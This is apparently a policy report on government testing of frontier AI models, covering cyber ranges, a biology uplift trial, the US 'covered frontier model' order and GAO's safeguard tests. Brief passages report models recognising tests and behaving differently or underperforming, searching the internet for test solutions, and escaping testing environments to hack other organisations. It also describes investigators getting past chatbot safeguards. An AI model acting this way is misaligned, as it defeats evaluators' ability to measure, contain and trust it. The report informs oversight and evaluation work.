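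For some purposes, the exact success rate hardly matters. An attacker who can try ten times, with the same chance each time, has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate is 30%, and about a 69% chance if it is 11%, the bottom of the interval. In a defended network, though, a failed attempt may alert someone, and the attacker may not get ten tries. The success rate then matters a lot, as does how easily defenders can detect the model's failed attempts.

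Small differences between models can mislead in the same way. On expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap The Decoder noted was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's own score had fallen by more than that since April, when it was 73%, though the institute may have changed the tasks in between. Evaluators can help readers by publishing the uncertainty with the score. In July, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) put 95% error bars on each model's results.

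None of these intervals accounts for differences between networks. The 76–100% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra applies to further attempts on Zero Energy. A different hardened network might be much easier or much harder, and twelve successes on one network provide little evidence either way.

### How fast the achievable tasks are getting longer

UK AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The institute assigns each narrow task the time a human expert would need, runs the model on all the tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The institute then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models of each period to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

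In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The tasks models can complete would get about 5.9 times longer in a year at the faster rate, compared with about 2.8 times at the slower one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said in May that it did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

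These estimates rest on limited data. Human experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Once a model passes all the longest tasks, testers know only that its horizon is longer than those tasks.

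The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but attackers can use more tokens, so the horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

The speed of the trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Separate data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, gave 4.2 months. This agreement supports the estimate of the past trend, but AISI warned that the curve does not predict the future.

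### A controlled trial in biology

Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without a model and comparing the results. They compare groups because a person can't do the same task for the first time twice. If the groups are large enough, differences in talent and experience roughly cancel out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All participants received four hours of training in using language models. Then 76 worked with the internet alone, and 77 also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

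The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

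The models may still have helped. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

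Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because the planned one had very little statistical power, so the pooled estimate deserves less weight. Together, the results make a small benefit more likely than none for these novices and models, and a very large benefit unlikely.

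The trial's results may not hold for 2026 models. Participants got the newest models in the trial late, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task, a weakness that later models may not have. People are also getting better at using models. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, though those who uploaded more did no better in cell culture.

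Some obstacles will probably last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle a sample better than text can. The trial also left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But it tested only novices. Trained scientists can spot a model's mistakes and might gain more from its help, so a government worried about them would need a different trial. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

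### Cryptography, where developers disclosed the findings

Evidence of a capability sometimes comes from a developer rather than a government test. On 2 December 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps stored data and communications secret. They said that AI companies had recently disclosed findings that affect how secure some of today's cryptography is (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

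The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. That conclusion does not rule out a slower or narrower threat. The agencies did not say which systems were affected, according to The Paypers, and they gave no technical requirements or timetable. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms.

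Shortly before, Anthropic had published theoretical results from unreleased Claude models. The models had found a method for quantum computers that would, in theory, solve some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards faster than known methods, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. At real sizes, the method is much slower than existing ones, the company said in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). The agencies did not say whether these results were among the disclosures. They may well have meant other discoveries, since Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

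Evidence like this has different strengths from a range result. Cryptographers can check a mathematical method without access to the model that found it, and a sound method remains valid even if the model rarely finds one. But a disclosure shows only what a company looked for, found and chose to report. The agencies gave no sign that they had measured how often a model makes such discoveries or checked whether other models could make them.

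Officials also had reason to act before the threat was practical. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

### The gap between a test and the world

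A cyber range can be easier than a real network. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to investigate and respond. The institute had also turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

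Still, a real network can be easier to compromise than a range. Many organisations run old systems that nobody has patched for years, and Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Help Net Security reported that he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That is a reasonable judgement, but he was not reporting a measurement.

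Some testers have begun evaluating models in more realistic settings. Irregular, a private evaluator that worked with OpenAI, uses challenges built on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In a defensive exercise, UK AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. Neither exercise shows how a model would perform against people trying to stop it.

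Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators need good tools, a large budget and skill to get the best performance out of a model, a process they call elicitation, and they have limited amounts of each. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A better scaffold or a human partner could also have raised the scores on Zero Energy. The institute called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

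Results can also mislead when a model recognises the test. It may have seen the questions in training, which raises its score without making it more capable. It may also notice signs that a network is artificial, such as the absence of real users, and behave differently than it would on a real one. Testers would underestimate its capability if it tried less hard, and overestimate its safety if it behaved more carefully. Keeping questions private helps prevent memorisation but doesn't make a simulated network look real. Models also look for shortcuts, and The Decoder reported that some searched the internet for solutions during UK AISI's cyber tests. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, which prevents such searches but makes the range less realistic.

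Even careful test results go out of date quickly. A newer version of Mythos Preview changed the institute's assessment of that model within about a month, without a new product launch. If the 4.7-month doubling time held, models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long by the end of a six-month review. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

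In July UK AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Haigh expected open models comparable with Astra during 2027. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards disabled, which ordinary Astra customers cannot do. Once open-weight models catch up, far more people will be able to use models this capable without safeguards.

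## The American test for a "covered frontier model"

In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score on a cyber range before the government gets involved. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. President Donald Trump gave the director this responsibility in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*.

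An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal agencies, and most of this one is about securing government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 deals with frontier models. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not require any company to hand over a model.

### The text of Section 3

The full order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave three officials 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (through the NSA director) and the homeland security secretary (through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers, does not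 appear in the order.

Section 3(a) requires the officials to create a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This is the order's whole definition of the term, and it contains no score, no example of a task that a covered model can do, and no figure for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Officials decide what "advanced" means, and whether "cyber capabilities" means finding flaws, exploiting them or carrying out a whole attack. They also choose the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on.

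The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. None of these officials has a veto. The "determination" could be the choice of a threshold or the judgement that a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, which is probably right, since the order names nobody else to judge individual models. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

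Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for "up to 30 days before they plan to release such models" to "other trusted partners". A trusted partner is an organisation or state that gets a restricted model before, or instead of, general release.

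The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which usually comes before the public release, though press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, government access could begin on 1 September. If the period ran back from the public release, access would begin on 2 October, when the banks already had the model. The order's wording does not clearly cover a model that goes straight to the public without a partner stage.

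Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. "Access" could mean anything from a login on the company's servers to a copy of the weights. The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, among other things, and leaves the details to officials and companies. It gives the government no power to extend the period or stop a release if a test goes badly.

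Developers and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements. Operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might qualify, because Section 2 directs CISA to help them get access to covered models where appropriate. Allied governments could also be trusted partners, but the order doesn't mention them or entitle them to be, so whether and when UK AISI gets access depends on the policy American officials adopt.

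Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to Section 3, and the government keeps its powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation.

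The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), written for Congress, noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing budgets. It was also unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmark. An agency can comply by building a poor benchmark, so staff and money matter almost as much as the order's wording.

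### From the August deadline to December

The administration began deciding who could use new models before it had finished the framework. On 26 June OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration approved, as the administration had requested. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quoted the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Three weeks later Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This was much less collaborative than the selection process in the order.

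Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House still did not publish it and would not say when companies would start using it.

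One of its rules, an exemption for open-weight models, became public anyway. Officials told companies about it at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Trump's order refers to "AI models" in general, so officials must have added the exemption while designing the framework.

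The exemption probably matters little for Chinese models, because a Chinese developer was unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA, and the government can download an open-weight model on the day of its release. It matters more for American developers. If one of them planned to release a dangerous open-weight model, the framework would not give the government access before the release, even though nobody can undo such a release.

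On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He was partly talking about using the models, not just testing them, since the agency wants to acquire and field advanced AI faster. A national security memorandum of 5 June, which the Congressional Research Service describes alongside the order, also directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

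The agency that decides which models are covered is therefore also eager to use them. This may improve its tests, because people who break into networks for a living can recognize a useful tool. But a developer would want to know whether the NSA could use a model for its own operations during those 30 days, and the order allows for restrictions on "use" without setting any. Kosiba named no companies, and he did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model or whether the pre-release arrangement was fully running.

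OpenAI has come closest to confirming that it takes part. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. He also mentioned working with safety institutes in the US and the UK, so he may have meant CAISI's testing as well as the NSA's. Anthropic and Google reviewed the draft framework, but that does not show that either submitted a model under it. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, apparently because the White House wanted to review new models first. This suggests but does not prove that American officials were testing the model.

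Neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose a review or its results. There is no public list of covered frontier models, and Astra's submission does not prove that the NSA director designated it as one.

### The White House accord and the "super intelligence" reorganisation

On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reported that the signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities through robust internal controls, set up internal teams to do so, work with independent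 outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December, the companies are to have their internal teams and auditors in place and announce how they will introduce the controls. These controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for them are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that their timetable for controls will cover both biological security and cyber security.

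These commitments don't alter Section 3, because they concern companies' own checks, while the order concerns government testing. The accord does cover some things the order leaves out, such as biology and models that misbehave without a malicious user. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if companies also rely on their own systems and hired evaluators. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

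Trump also signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, and by mid-October the NSA had a Super Intelligence Security Center, a name that appears in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This seems to be the NSA's existing AI Security Center under a new name.

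Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which he created in October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, may matter more. It is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Section 3 gives Clayton's office no role in the benchmark, and none of the announced changes removed the NSA director's authority over the threshold. But Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he could gain influence over the test without any change to the order. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the AP that the appointment was part of a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

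### Can a secret threshold be checked?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. Federal agencies also face a lawsuit over it. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. Such allegations are hard to prove or disprove while the framework stays private.

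The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. Mistakes are likely even if everyone is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is covered if it completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. In a test of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% would be wrongly covered about 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would be wrongly excluded about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, these error rates fall to about 3% and 2%. Outsiders don't currently know the number of attempts, so they can't judge how far to trust a designation near the line.

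The White House did not respond to CBS News' requests for comment, but there are decent arguments for secrecy. One is that developers could train on published tasks, which is why Scale keeps DualChem private. On the American test, developers might even want a lower score, because a covered model may be delayed and the government may have a say in who its first customers are. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill.

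A detailed threshold could also help an enemy. If officials published exactly what kind of network a covered model can break into, foreign intelligence services would learn which defences officials expect to fail.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks, and probably the exact score, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the rest. The framework is unclassified, and a developer could hardly train a model on a list of participating companies or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Officials could also describe the threshold in general terms. UK AISI describes its ranges that way and publishes how often each model completes them, which lets outsiders debate the results.

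The federation proposes a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take more time, which could be a problem within a 30-day window, though the assessor could review the benchmark itself in advance. Independence is another concern, because some of the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Those centres could catch technical errors but might be reluctant to accuse a sponsor of bending the rules.

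### What a cyber test before release can miss

Section 3 covers only cyber capability, so the classified benchmark would not flag a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen. The risk is not purely theoretical. Anthropic said in September that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

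The gap is probably narrower than it looks. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong in several fields, so a model that is dangerous in biology will often meet the cyber threshold too. The government could then use its access to test biology as well, because the order does not limit what it may test. CAISI's separate agreements also cover national security more broadly. A biology threshold would also be harder to apply in the time available, because a laboratory trial of uplift can easily take longer than 30 days.

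Leaving out specialised models is harder to excuse, because a company could train a model mainly on biological data that might never come near a cyber threshold. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) recommends similar benchmarks for other fields, including biological weapons, once models' capabilities there are advanced enough. That leaves open who would notice when they are, since the order provides no test for it.

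The institute, a think tank that generally supports the administration's AI policy, worries more about models that companies use internally before releasing them. It estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public models. The gap can be longer, as when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Before a release, employees can use the model for research, a spy can steal it, and the order's 30-day period may not have started. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, might never start that period.

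Events in the summer of 2026 support this criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked other organisations. Such harm happens while the developer is still testing, so a review tied to the release date can come too late to prevent it.

The phrase "under development" in Section 3(b) offers a partial answer, since a developer may consult the government early. The institute points out that it is unclear whether this includes access or testing, and at what stage. It suggests three remedies:

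- officials could interpret the existing framework to cover internal models;
- the president could require top companies to submit them;
- companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on the capabilities of their best internal models.

Under the institute's rule, a company would disclose any model that matched or beat its own best score on the classified benchmark. The rule would be hard to evade but could create a lot of work, because a company that trains models constantly may set a new record many times a year. The company would also need to run the benchmark often, or have the NSA run it. Regular reporting looks like the most practical of the three options, although the government would rely on the company's own numbers unless it tested some models itself.

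### How voluntary the arrangement is

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. A company can also take part once and decline the next time, for example because a review delayed its product or a rival skipped review.

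DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the Anthropic supply chain dispute. This happened before the framework existed and wasn't a refusal to be tested, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, the NSA is in charge of the threshold, and if it can lose a model it already uses, it can't count on getting access to the next one.

The main argument for a voluntary system is speed. Officials had a framework within 60 days of the order, and OpenAI's submission of Astra became public about a month later. By contrast, a 2025 bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment was still only a proposal in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Straits Times reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" going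 through the process.

Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models without writing detailed technical rules into law. Cairncross has a point about such rules, which would age badly. Officials could instead keep updating the test, as the order already has them do with the benchmark. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and proprietary models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed something in between, partly in response to companies' complaints that the government's reviews were ad hoc. He suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms help to regulate themselves under government supervision.

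Companies may also feel pressure to agree to reviews, even though they are voluntary. By the time the framework was ready, they had seen the Commerce Department restrict Anthropic's models and the White House approve OpenAI's customers. A developer that refused a review would have to consider whether the government might use some other power against it. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but their cooperation then depends on how the current administration behaves, and a later one could take a different view without amending the order. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects industry compliance.

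## Model properties that draw extra scrutiny

The five governments have not published the list of model characteristics that their ministers discussed in Sydney. Laws, official tests and government actions point to seven properties that draw extra attention: the scale of the model or its developer, dangerous capability, weak safeguards, open weights, foreign origin or control, action beyond instructions, and poor protection against theft. This list is an inference. Governments presumably care about the properties they measure, but a bad result may not lead to further review, and the ministers may have had other properties in mind.

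### Training compute and developer revenue

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks.

Compute is easy to check, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. For a typical language model, the usual approximation is:

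$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the compute, $N$ is the number of parameters that process each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is over it.

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 40 billion parameters per token, training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP despite the model's size, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

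Illinois's SB 315 uses a threshold based on the developer's revenue instead, set at more than $500 million. Revenue is even easier to check, since companies already keep accounts, and the threshold spares small firms the paperwork. But a company can build a strong model before it earns much. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai, a Beijing company, released it in June. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. It had doubled every year since 2022, and at that pace it would not pass $500 million until 2028. Investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July, so its low revenue did not mean it lacked money for training.

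Compute is also a poor guide to danger, because two models can use similar amounts and learn different things. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, removed hacking data from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber benchmark, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified these scores. If they are right, a compute threshold would treat the two versions alike even though one is better at hacking.

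A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from less compute, so more models with dangerous abilities fall below the threshold each year. Compute and revenue are still useful for deciding which models to test first, because no government has enough testers to examine every new model.

### Dangerous capability

A model has a dangerous capability if it can cause serious harm, or help someone cause it, for example by breaking into networks or designing a pathogen. This property comes closest to what governments worry about, and it is the basis of the NSA's classified cyber threshold. But it is much harder to measure than compute, and officials have to decide which result counts as dangerous.

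The British and American institutes' joint evaluation of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how much that decision matters. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. NIST reported that Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

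If officials set a threshold of 50% on the total score, Kimi K3 is well over halfway there, but it scores zero if they count only complete attacks. The better measure depends on who they think will use the model, because a skilled attacker might be able to finish the work from where the model stopped, and a novice could not.

Even the total score can vary between evaluations. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The gap between 21.4% and 24% is probably too large to be due to chance. Different settings may explain it, and they could determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it.

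A threshold can also become useless once every new model passes it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If officials had defined a dangerous biology model as one that matches a PhD scientist on such tasks, the definition would now cover frontier models in general and no longer help anyone decide which ones to examine first.

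Developers publish their own capability levels, which governments could use as triggers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

These levels are useful because the developer knows what its model can do before any government does. But the developer also writes the levels, runs the tests and can change both. Levels differ between companies, and some companies report nothing. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

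Self-reported results can be misleading even when every number is accurate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published benchmark results that put its V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen before seeing any results. DeepSeek wanted its model to look strong, whereas a developer whose model might be held back has an incentive to make it look weak.

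### Safeguards that fail

A model has weak safeguards if a user can get harmful help from it without much time or skill. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran the most prominent official test of this. GAO published its report on 18 November 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI.

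GAO used survey and web traffic data to select four popular platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators tested them in spring 2026 without telling the developers. The investigators randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty explosive attack and two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

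The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them every time and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld the prompts and methods and did not reveal which platform produced which result.

The investigators then assembled plans and checked them through research, expert consultations and site visits. They judged the plans largely viable but found mistakes, such as misplaced roads on a map and walls the platform had not accounted for, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). For safety reasons they did not test every instruction, so there may have been other errors.

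The companies' responses show how a product can refuse most harmful requests and still fail, since a user who can keep asking needs it to fail only a few times. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the test, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). It said three responses fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). If those were the only failures among the 325, ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended about 99% of the time, and GAO still obtained the help it sought.

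OpenAI also replayed the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts behind those three responses. This is some evidence of improvement, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and a replay is an easy test to pass because it doesn't reword refused requests as a real attacker would.

Detection did not work well either. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety reasons or by mistake.

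Anthropic correctly objected that the test could not measure uplift because GAO had not compared the platforms with ordinary sources of information. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, who had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. The test is therefore good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards on all four products, but weak evidence of how much the products would help a real attacker.

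GAO acknowledged that it ran too few trials to establish statistical significance or rank the platforms. Its results apply to the versions on sale in the spring and the kind of account it used. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said that GAO's paid American accounts were lower-risk than free or foreign ones and that the company moderates them differently.

GAO made no recommendations, and its report does not require any agency to examine the four products further. Hassan plans to hold hearings when she takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January.

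CAISI's safeguard tests have a different weakness: the results depend on how the tester words the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without saying why. Running only one of these sets could therefore mislead a tester about how strong the safeguards are.

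### Open weights and the lag behind the frontier

Officials can check in a minute whether a developer has put a model's weights online. Open weights let a hospital or a ministry run AI on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and researchers need them for some kinds of safety work. The danger of releasing them depends on what the model can do, because the developer cannot take them back.

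AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why releasing a model's weights is permanent. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban accounts, block requests with a separate filter and repair a safeguard after someone defeats it. These measures require control over access to the model, which the developer loses by publishing the weights. Training the model to refuse still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, the testers simply asked again.

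Governments therefore want to know how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. In July 2026 it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

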